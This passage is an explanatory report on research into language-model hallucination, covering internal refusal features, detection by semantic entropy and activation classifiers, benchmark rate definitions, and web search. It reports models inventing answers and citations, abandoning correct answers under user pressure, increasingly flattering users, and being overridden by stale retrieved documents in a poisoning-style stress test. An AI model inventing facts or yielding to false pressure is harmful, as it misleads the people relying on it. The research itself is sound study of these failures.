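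One example suggests how a model can invent an answer instead of declining. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined. Karpathy's name weakly activated several features that respond to known names, and these suppressed the refusal even though the model had no paper of his to give. A famous deep learning paper was then a plausible continuation for a deep learning researcher. Inhibiting those features strongly enough made the model decline.

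### The same signals in other models

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2. They counted a player, film, song or city as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter version decline to answer nearly every test question about unknown names, and could also make it decline to answer a question about a famous basketball player. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The features came from the base model but also controlled refusals in the chat version, so Ferrando and colleagues think post-training made use of a distinction that pretraining had already produced.

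Not every model declines by default as Claude does. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 factual questions. The model answered 30% correctly and 51% wrongly, and declined 19%. It declined only questions about events after its training data ended, nearly all of which mention a year. It never declined questions about obscure older facts, and it got two-thirds of them wrong. Among 32,768 features, Kazei found one that starts a refusal but none that marks an invented answer, so answering looks like the default in this model. Llama 3.2 3B is closer to Claude, and declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it did not answer correctly. Kazei attributes the difference between the two small models to post-training.

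In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) suggest why a model may still answer when it has a usable internal signal that it doesn't know. They tested ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that had no answer or lacked the passage needed to find one. The parts of the network that push towards answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that push towards declining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result. Strengthening the later parts reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions that they refused from 32.0% to 41.5%.

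Recognizing a name is also weak evidence that a model knows the facts. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, on famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Before the models produced a word, a classifier reading their activations separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, even in the smallest model. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random famous name above a random invented one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet under a strict judge, the smallest model gave fully correct answers for none of 42 famous athletes, and the largest for 19. A more lenient judge passed 6 and 33. The smallest model recognized many names without reliably knowing the facts, as Claude did with Karpathy.

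### Neurons that predict hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for the signal in individual neurons, the small units that make up a network's layers. They sampled answers to trivia questions from six open models and trained a classifier on neuron activity, with a penalty that removed all but the most useful neurons, fewer than one in a thousand. On trivia questions, the classifier distinguished true from false answers with 70 to 84% accuracy using these neurons, against 56 to 68% using the same number of random neurons. On questions about invented things, its accuracy was 96.7% for Llama-3.3-70B but only 43.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, where random neurons did better.

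Amplifying the neurons generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, drop correct answers when challenged and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to supply whatever the user asks for. That fits Naboulsi's suspicion that models invent citations because users request them in the prompt. However, the neurons also predicted hallucination in base models, so they seem to arise before post-training.

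Later work supports the prediction more than the idea of a dedicated set of neurons. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested five models on six subjects, including law, finance and code. The classifiers' AUROC was 0.783 on the subject they were trained on and 0.563 on a different one. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the detection result in two 4-billion-parameter models. However, 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma 3 4B were highly correlated with neurons that were not selected, so other sets might have worked equally well. Switching off the selected neurons lowered that model's trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, which is unexpected if those neurons cause false answers. The scoring counted refusals as wrong, so extra refusals may explain some of the drop.

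### Having a fact and failing to use it

A model can also hold the relevant facts and still answer wrongly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called TrapQA to separate such errors from ignorance. Its main part has 2,925 questions, each describing a scientist and offering two candidates. Both candidates fit the description except for one fact, which rules out one of them. For example, a physicist who taught at a university and made major contributions to modern physics, but did not formulate special relativity, could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein.

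Hu and colleagues also asked each model a separate question about each of the two candidates to check whether it had the decisive facts. They turned off web search and other tools throughout. The last column below gives the wrong choices as a share of the questions for which the model passed both checks.

| Model | Reasoning setting | Passed both checks | Then chose wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 76.3% | 19.0% |
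| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 86.3% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | off | 59.5% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | on | 79.3% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | low | 97.1% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | high | 97.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 85.5% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 87.0% | 6.3% |

Lack of knowledge still contributed to errors, and models chose wrongly 19 to 41% of the time when they had failed at least one check. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight configurations made no errors, so the models could compare the candidates once they had the facts. Longer reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot, GPT-5.2 slightly and Gemini not at all. Gemini had helped write the questions, so its low error rates are hard to compare with those of the other models.

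Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to shortcuts, which are associations so common in the training text that they override the detail that matters. They suggest that these shortcuts link particular people to particular awards or institutions, but they could not inspect the training data to confirm this. A general pull towards the more famous name does not explain the errors, since every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. A second set of 500 everyday questions produced similar mistakes. In the paper's main example, a person asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away, and many models recommend walking. Error rates on this second set ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning.

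A conversation can keep a model from giving a correct answer that it gave earlier. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) tested this with a scripted user who insisted on a false answer to a question that the model had already answered correctly in two wordings. Once the model gave in, the researchers asked the question again, including different parts of the conversation in the input. With the same parameters, Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly in 16 of 46 cases when it received the whole conversation and in 42 when it received only the original question and a neutral acknowledgment. The size of the gap is uncertain because an earlier run gave 7 of 46 for the whole conversation. The differences in Qwen and DeepSeek models were not statistically reliable.

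The wording of the pressure also mattered. With twelve rewritten versions of a one-message challenge, models adopted the false answer less often than with the standard version, by an average of 13 percentage points in Qwen 3.5 4B and 29 in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Dutta and colleagues tested a rule that automatically asked the question again in a fresh chat whenever a model changed its answer. This was not a complete remedy, because it also discarded genuine corrections. On 200 questions where the user was right to object, correct answers fell from 163 to 0.

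### Asking the model how sure it is

A user can ask the model for a confidence figure along with its answer. If the model is calibrated, about nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. But the model generates the figure through the same loop as the answer, and nothing guarantees that it reflects the internal signals described above. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2022 in which models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and could estimate the probability that their own answers were correct. However, a short list of options makes the task easier, and OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 showed that post-training can damage calibration.

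Models may also express no doubt unless someone asks. Brzezinka collected 2,520 answers about athletes from the Polish models, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people. The models refused twice and hedged once. The other answers were plain assertions, even though the models' activations distinguished the invented names almost perfectly.

Another possibility is to judge an answer by the probabilities the model gave to its tokens, rather than by what the model says. In Kazei's test, the average probability per token was about 0.90 in correct answers and 0.86 in the others, but the two groups overlapped so much that the average was little use for judging a single answer. The invented answers with the highest probabilities averaged about 0.95. Companies may also withhold these numbers. When Thoria and colleagues ran their tests, users could get probabilities for only the top 20 tokens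 at each step from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none from Claude models.

### Asking the same question several times

If a model is guessing, its guesses should vary. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a measure called semantic entropy, published in *Nature* in 2024. A program asks the same question several times, with random sampling switched on, and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go together if each implies the other, so "7 March" and "the seventh of March" count as one. In the simplest version, if p<sub>k</sub> is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

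H = −Σ p<sub>k</sub> ln p<sub>k</sub>

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Suppose the program collects ten answers:

- If all ten mean the same, there is one group with p = 1, and H = −1 × ln 1 = 0.
- If they split 5, 3 and 2, then H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 ≈ 1.03.
- If all ten differ, H = ln 10 ≈ 2.30, the maximum for ten answers.

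An operator chooses an entropy cutoff and treats answers above it as suspect. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which gives an entropy of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, the highest possible for three answers, so any cutoff below that would have flagged these answers.

If the model had produced the same wrong date ten times, the entropy would have been 0, the same as for ten correct answers, and further samples would not have helped. Thoria and colleagues describe how this can happen in models that write out their reasoning. A model may settle on a wrong approach early and repeat it on every attempt, or it may remain uncertain to the end. Disagreement among its answers reveals the problem only in the second case. They tested nine models on mathematics, science and coding problems, and their predictions about how the two patterns would differ held in 20 of 23 combinations of model and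 test. Semantic entropy can also raise false alarms when a question has many correct answers, such as a request to name any river in France.

### Reading the activations

A classifier trained on a model's activations needs only one pass through the model and does not depend on disagreement among repeated answers. To build one, developers record the model's activations on a set of questions, label its answers as right or wrong, and fit a formula that converts activations into a probability of error. In principle, the classifier can catch a mistake that the model makes every time, if the activations differ from those behind a correct answer.

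A classifier can score well by using cues in the question rather than anything about the model's knowledge. If a set mixes easy old facts with events after the training data ended, for example, a mention of 2025 can be enough to predict the result. Kazei compared classifiers that read activations with classifiers that saw only the question and its category. For predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would be right, the activations added at most 3 percentage points of accuracy. They added more for predicting whether a model would decline to answer or invent an answer, 7.4 points in Qwen and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. Llama 3.2 3B had a much stronger signal of correctness, which added about 25 points on one set of factual questions. Most of that signal carried over to other sets, but the signals in Qwen and Gemma did not.

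The results below, all from open models, show how far performance depends on what a detector has to tell apart.

| Detector | Task | Models | AUROC | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, five samples | Famous or invented athletes | Four Polish models, 1.5B–11B | 0.71–0.83 | Brzezinka |
| Activation classifier | Famous or invented athletes | Same four | 0.99–1.00 | Brzezinka |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | Right or wrong about famous athletes | Same four | 0.87 at best | Brzezinka |
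| Activation classifier | Right or wrong about famous athletes | Same four | 0.93 at best | Brzezinka |
| Semantic entropy | Answerable or unanswerable questions | Ten models, 3B–14B | 0.42–0.60 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Activation classifier | Answerable or unanswerable questions | Same ten | 0.81–0.91 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Semantic entropy | Right or wrong choice of scientist | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53 | Hu and colleagues |
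| Three activation classifiers | Right or wrong choice of scientist | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57–0.66 | Hu and colleagues |

The 0.93 result comes from one model and 42 athletes, and Brzezinka calls it suggestive. The activation classifiers do worst on the scientist questions, where they only slightly outperform semantic entropy, which is barely better than chance. Hu and colleagues note that wrong choices on these questions are often confident, which leaves little disagreement for semantic entropy to measure. A checker that compared the finished answer with both scientists' full profiles reached 0.987 on the same questions.

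## How often models state falsehoods, with and without web search

Published hallucination rates for the same family of models can differ more than fiftyfold. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of around 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 models on LongFact, a test of long answers on well-documented topics. On HalluHard's own test, GPT-5-thinking had a rate of 64.8%. Both figures can be right, because the tests differ in their questions, in what counts as an error and in the total that errors are divided by.

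### Three rates from one set of answers

Researchers have published versions of three different figures as "the hallucination rate". Suppose a model receives 1,000 questions, answers 500 correctly and 50 wrongly, and declines the other 450. The 50 wrong answers are 5% of all questions (the error rate), 9.1% of the 550 questions the model attempted, and 10% of the 500 it did not answer correctly.

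In this example the three figures are fairly close. For models that answer nearly everything or decline nearly everything, they come apart:

| Responses to 1,000 questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempted questions | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 right, 50 wrong, 450 declined | 5% | 9.1% | 10% |
| 990 right, 10 wrong, 0 declined | 1% | 1% | 100% |
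| 10 right, 10 wrong, 980 declined | 1% | 50% | 1% |

The third model scores far better than the second in the last column, even though the second is excellent and the third is nearly useless. That column measures what a model does when it does not have the right answer, but not how often this happens. The middle column is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to believe an answer.

Tests also differ in whether they count false claims or answers that contain at least one false claim. If each claim has a 10% chance of being false and the errors are independent, a model that gives five-claim answers has an error rate of 10% per claim but 41% per answer. Some tests count a true statement as a hallucination if the source cited for it does not support it.

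### What models know without looking anything up

The rate in the last column comes from a test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, covering 42 topics in six fields, including law, health, business and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without web search or other tools.

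A new version, 1.1, followed in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, then corrected some and added others, which left 3,000. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, marks each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Artificial Analysis reports three figures from these marks:

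- Accuracy is the share of all questions with a correct answer.
- The hallucination rate is incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted).
- The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it runs from −100 to 100 and abstentions cost nothing.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that when the benchmark launched in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. The most accurate models were often the most likely to guess. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were near the top for accuracy, but their hallucination rates were over three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model that declined to answer more often.

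Hallucination rates still varied widely in spring 2026. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, at 57%, but the newsletter karozieminski put the model's hallucination rate at 86%, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Figures from Artificial Analysis (2026) in June work out to a net score of 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which implies an accuracy of about 55%. So GPT-5.5 and Gemini were about equally accurate, but GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to 37% of all questions and Gemini to 22%.

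The table below shows accuracy and hallucination rates for six models. The last two columns and the hallucination rate of Claude Fable 5.2 are calculated from the other figures. Scores on the two versions of the test are not comparable.

| Model | Version and date | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of right and wrong answers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1, spring 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 39% |
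| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1, spring 2026 | about 55% | 50% | 22% | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1, September 2026 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1, September 2026 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1, December 2026 | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1, November 2026 | at least 45% | 4.2% | at most 2.3% | at most 5% |

The two Claude models from September show how much the denominator can exaggerate a change. Fable 5.1's hallucination rate was nine percentage points higher than Fable 5's, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that their net scores were level. The newer model attempted more questions and, per 100 questions, gave about two more right answers and two more wrong ones, which offset each other.

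The 4.2% figure for Gemini 4 Carbon, by contrast, overstates how often the model gives wrong answers. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's model, then unreleased, hallucinates 4.2% of the time. Under Artificial Analysis's definition, this is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model did not answer correctly. Voss also reports that the rate was the lowest among models with an accuracy of at least 45%, so Carbon gave wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all questions. But it also left a large share unanswered or partly answered, possibly more than half.

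By early December, Gemini 4 Argon had the same rounded rate as Carbon (4%) on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, and Claude Fable 5.2 led on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). Whether Carbon or Fable is the better choice depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. The net score adds one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, which favors Fable. If each wrong answer subtracted five points, Fable would score about 19 and Carbon at least 33.

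In December, LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. In August, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%. Judging by their names, both are tiny models with between one and two billion parameters. A model of that size can store few specialist facts, so a low rate mostly means that it declines to answer. The third row of the made-up example shows the same pattern, which is a good reason to ignore any hallucination rate reported without an accuracy figure.

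### Right once and right every time

Most tests include each question only once. A person who relies on a model may ask it much the same question many times, in different words, and wants a correct answer each time.

A model can score well when asked each question once and still be quite unreliable. If it has a 97% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, and its errors are independent, it has only about an 86% chance of answering correctly five times in a row. If it instead fails on the same 3% of questions every time, it will still answer 97% of them correctly on all five tries. A test has to repeat its questions to distinguish these two cases.

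*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, looked for such instability in the chatbots that people use. Staff put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Some were simple factual queries, and others were about contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Fact checkers scored the answers by hand against their own benchmark answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

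In Full Fact's study, the chatbots were reliable on many of the questions, and none repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. Most of their mistakes were easy to miss in a fluent answer, such as presenting old figures or policies as current, or giving the rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. The study's 22 questions are too few to give a general error rate, but repeating them daily let Full Fact see failures that a single round of testing would have missed or mistaken for the normal answer.

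The answer to the same question can change from one day to the next because sampling may produce different tokens, the company may alter the model or its instructions, or a chatbot with web search may find different pages.

### How web search enters an answer

AA-Omniscience tests memory alone, while many products now search the web before they answer. This is a form of retrieval, which means fetching documents and giving them to the model along with the question. The details vary between products, but the usual sequence is:

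1. The model, or a program around it, turns the user's question into a search query.
2. A search engine returns a short list of results. The search tool that Artificial Analysis gives to models in one of its tests of office work returns five, each with a title, an address and a description.
3. The system opens some of the pages and extracts their text. A checking program that Fan and colleagues built typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF per round, and can run five rounds.
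4. If the text is too long, the system cuts it into blocks and keeps those that best match the question. To compare them it usually converts each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Fan and colleagues' program keeps roughly 1,500 words.
5. The product adds these passages to the model's input, and the model generates an answer token by token as before, often with links to the pages.

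Web search gives a model facts it did not learn in training and can correct outdated ones. It greatly improves accuracy on short factual questions. In the 2024 paper that introduced SimpleQA, GPT-4o answered about 38% of the questions correctly without search. Fan and colleagues cite accuracies of 90% for a version of GPT-4o and 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking, both with web search. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, so there is little room for further improvement.

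Each step can also go wrong, starting with the query. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a request that mentions MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. A model that can't identify the term may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful. For questions about news, the hardest step seems to be finding the right page. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a test in which Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford University and the company Together AI asked six models with search tools about the news. The models were weakest at finding the relevant reports.

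A model can also misread the right page. Summarization tests isolate this step because the model is given the document and only has to summarize it faithfully. Voss quotes July 2026 hallucination rates from the company Vectara's leaderboard: 7% for GPT-5.4, 5% for a model from Mistral and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer and larger models are not necessarily better at this.

### When the page is out of date

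A web search can return a genuine, relevant page that is out of date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 questions whose correct answers had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the rules of online platforms. For example, doctors once routinely recommended vitamin D with calcium to prevent fractures, but official guidance has since withdrawn or narrowed such advice. In 2024, the US Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old doctrine under which courts deferred to federal agencies.

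The researchers first asked each question without any document. If the model answered correctly, they gave it one document supporting the old answer and asked again. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly at first, but got 74 of those 83 (89%) wrong when given the outdated document.

GPT-5.5's 89% in medicine is best read as a measure of how completely a document can override what a strong model knows, not as the share of medical searches that go wrong. The experiment always supplied only an outdated document, whereas a real search returns several results, most of which may be up to date. The instructions also made a large difference in other models. Llama and Qwen models abandoned 30% and 37% of their correct answers when they simply received the document, and 66% and 75% when the prompt told them to follow it. Under that instruction, the largest Llama and Qwen models abandoned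 91% and 85% of their correct answers in medicine, about the same as GPT-5.5 in what Ahmed and colleagues call a stress test.

Retrieval works only because models tend to follow the documents they are given. When researchers supplied current documents, four open models followed them in 97 to 100% of trials. But the models did not distinguish well between current and outdated documents.

In a further experiment with 50 of the changed recommendations, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document the same and altered only the supposed date of the question, so that the document was valid in one version and obsolete in the other. Even when given the dates, the models changed their answers only modestly. When the prompt also stated when the old recommendation stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the correct answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. The larger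 models could evidently use this information when it was stated, but most web pages don't include it. Ranking search results partly by how recent they were reduced the failures by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, provided the dates were accurate.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

The most detailed evidence on whether the pages a model links to support its answers comes from HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues released in February 2026. It has 950 starting questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on computer programming. One legal question asks whether a court would admit a witness's testimony that a defendant had planned to be in a distant city. A programming question asks for five Scala libraries that perform a particular networking task. The research questions use papers published up to 2023, half with more than 1,000 citations and half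 with 5 to 30.

Each starting question begins a three-turn conversation. A second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions based on the exchange so far. Every question includes an instruction to support factual claims with citations, and the tested model receives the whole conversation each time it answers.

An automated judge then picks out claims in the answers, searches for the cited sources and reads their full text, including PDFs where it can get them. A claim passes only if the source exists as described and its content supports the claim. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail on either count. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 conversations per subject and checked up to five claims per answer, for a maximum of 1,500 claims for each model and subject. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so they scored each of those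 responses as a whole and failed it if it contained any package, import or function call that does not exist.

Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper is real and the citation is correct, but the paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time, which is nearly the opposite of the claim. A reader who checked only that the link worked would have missed the error.

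Fan and colleagues ran two models with and without web search. Different readings of their results support opposite claims about whether it helps:

| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
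| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search lowered both averages and six of the eight individual rates, most of them by a lot. It raised GPT's rate on legal cases by 2.1 points and Claude's on programming by 3.3, but neither rise is good evidence that search increased hallucination. Without search, GPT-5.2's legal rate was 28.8% at low reasoning effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, so changing the effort level moved the rate by more than 2.1 points, and in no consistent direction. For programming, there were 600 responses in each condition, and chance could easily produce a gap of three points.

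Search helped models find real sources much more than it helped them represent those sources accurately. On the research questions, the share of GPT's claims with a missing or wrongly described source fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while the share whose content lacked support fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Claude, source failures fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%. The *HalluHard* leaderboard site also reports that search reduces faulty references but that support for the content remains difficult, especially when the source is a PDF. Search is one reason invented references, the best-known kind of hallucination, have become less common. It takes longer to notice when a real reference is attached to an unsupported claim.

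Claude's advantage may come partly from the sources it chose. Fan and colleagues found that it cited encyclopedias much more often than GPT, which cited research papers more often. Many of those papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the link. An encyclopedia entry is easier to represent correctly, although the paper might have been the better source.

In these conversations, hallucination rates on subjects that required citations tended to rise from one turn to the next, and 3 to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again later. In programming, rates fell over the conversation because the follow-up questions became narrower.

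In a separate set of 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about obscure works of art and research papers, and about invented ones. The models declined to answer more often when the work was invented, and gave false answers more often when it was real but obscure. This fits evidence from models' internal features that a slightly familiar name can suppress a refusal even when the model lacks the facts.

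In HalluHard, a true statement fails if the source cited for it doesn't support it, so the percentages are not the share of statements that are false. The models without search also had to cite sources from memory, which few users would ask them to do. The judge makes mistakes too. On more than 120 claims, it agreed with two human annotators' joint verdict on content 87.9% of the time, while the two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The judge is accurate enough to show a drop from 84% to 30%, but not to separate models that are a few points apart.

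### What hard tests say about everyday questions

Test designers choose questions that models get wrong, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. Artificial Analysis removed its easiest questions in October, and Fan and colleagues looked for subjects that are seldom written about. The error rates on these two tests are too high to apply to a typical request, such as rewording an email or explaining a common idea. On the easier tests, SimpleQA with search and LongFact, recent models were wrong at most a few percent of the time.

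Everyday conditions can also be harder than a test. Search tools helped models on a Google benchmark, but Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* notes that real newsroom work involves messier material, less time and more specialized subjects than a set of prepared questions.

Among everyday subjects, news has the highest published error rate. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested how AI assistants answer questions about the news. The assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the evaluated answers, across languages and regions, according to the data-graphics site Voronoi. A long answer counts toward that rate even if it has only one serious flaw, and misrepresenting a report covers more than stating a falsehood. Newer assistants have also replaced those of 2025. But news combines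 several of the conditions under which retrieval fails, since the facts are recent, older reports remain online and the answer has to match a particular source. Full Fact found related weaknesses in 2026, though it used a small set of questions and the overall result was better.

How often people get false answers depends heavily on what they ask. Questions about well-known facts that have not changed are fairly safe, while questions about obscure details, recently changed rules, rules that vary by place, and the exact content of a cited document are much riskier. Even a low error rate adds up with regular use. If 3% of answers are wrong and the errors are independent, someone who asks one question a day has about a 60% chance of getting at least one wrong answer in a month.

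## Other documented failings, and which have faded

Warnings about what language models get wrong go out of date almost as quickly as hallucination rates. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) used 20 newer models to repeat the tests behind 50 widely cited findings. Almost half of the effects had largely disappeared and most of the others had shrunk, but three had grown. Someone who learned about chatbots' faults from a 2023 article may now be watching for the wrong ones.

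### How to tell whether a failing has faded

The 20 models came from eight developers and were released between July 2024 and September 2026. They include small and large models, with open and closed weights. For each finding, Queen and Zou ran the same test on these models and calculated a relative effect size, e, which is 1 if the effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 if it is gone. They fitted a trend line to the results by release date and took its value for September 30, 2026. They called the finding expired if at most a fifth of the original effect remained (e ≤ 0.2).

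An expired failing can still occur. Suppose the original paper reported that a model invented 55% of its references, and e is the new rate divided by the old one. The finding then expires once the trend line falls to 11%.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters; arithmetic in bases other than ten; missing facts in the middle of a long text; inventing references; abandoning correct answers when challenged |
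| Weakened | 17 (34%) | The reversal curse; questions that require combining two facts; invented software packages; hallucination in niche subjects; judges' preference for longer answers |
| Persists or strengthened | 8 (16%) persist, 3 (6%) strengthened | Mostly preferences and judgments. The three that strengthened are judges' preference for their own output, praise that follows the user's preference, and uneven choices when asked for a random number |

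Most of the findings no longer held or had weakened substantially within 15 months of publication. Some faded much faster than others, according to the Russian journalist Губайловский in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"). Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic about six weeks after researchers described this, but continued to stereotype Black women as "resilient" for more than three years.

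The trend line describes models in general, but a person usually relies on just one. Queen and Zou note that a finding can expire even though the effect remains strong in some models. Successive versions of one model can also differ. *The Moving Target* tested three generations each of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five benchmarks related to trustworthiness. Scores shifted between neighboring generations by much more than would be expected if nothing had really changed. An "expired" verdict is therefore a reason to expect that a new model lacks the failing, but it can't replace testing that model.

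The percentages also depend on the choice of findings. Developers are most likely to know about and train against widely cited failings, so obscure ones may last longer. Even if the 50 findings were a random sample of all published ones, the margin of error on the 44% would be about 14 percentage points.

An effect may also look weaker because the new test differs from the old one in some detail. Queen and Zou ran reproduction checks. The best check is to run the original model again, but companies often withdraw old models. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) finished its measurements on June 11, 2026, and by August 17, ten of the fifteen models it named were no longer available.

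### Invented references

In 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, write brief literature reviews. They looked up each reference and found that 55% were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented references, though some models still do. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on the study, Turner (2026) describes the rate for the leading models as "at or approaching zero".

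A literature review is a fairly easy test because the model can choose to cite only papers it knows. The research questions in HalluHard are harder because they ask about particular papers. Without web search, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave a missing or wrongly described source for roughly a third of their claims on these questions. Those models are older than the ones in Queen and Zou's example, so progress since then may explain part of the gap. The difficulty of the questions probably matters too, since hallucination in niche subjects has weakened but not disappeared. The same is true of invented software packages, where a model tells a programmer to install a code library that does not exist.

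Invented references have become more common in published research. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large online collections. The number of nonexistent references rose sharply after researchers began using language models widely, reaching a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025 alone. Lawyers have also submitted invented references to courts. These counts could rise even if models invent references less often, because they also depend on how many people use the models, which models they use and whether anyone checks the references. The 2025 total also can't reflect models that came out in 2026.

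As invented references become rarer, checking that a source exists catches fewer of the remaining errors. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, link to web pages, but Petrova (2026) reports in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* that one in nine of their claims lacks support in the cited source. A test designed in 2023 to count fake references would miss this problem.

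### Why letter counting improved more than reversed facts

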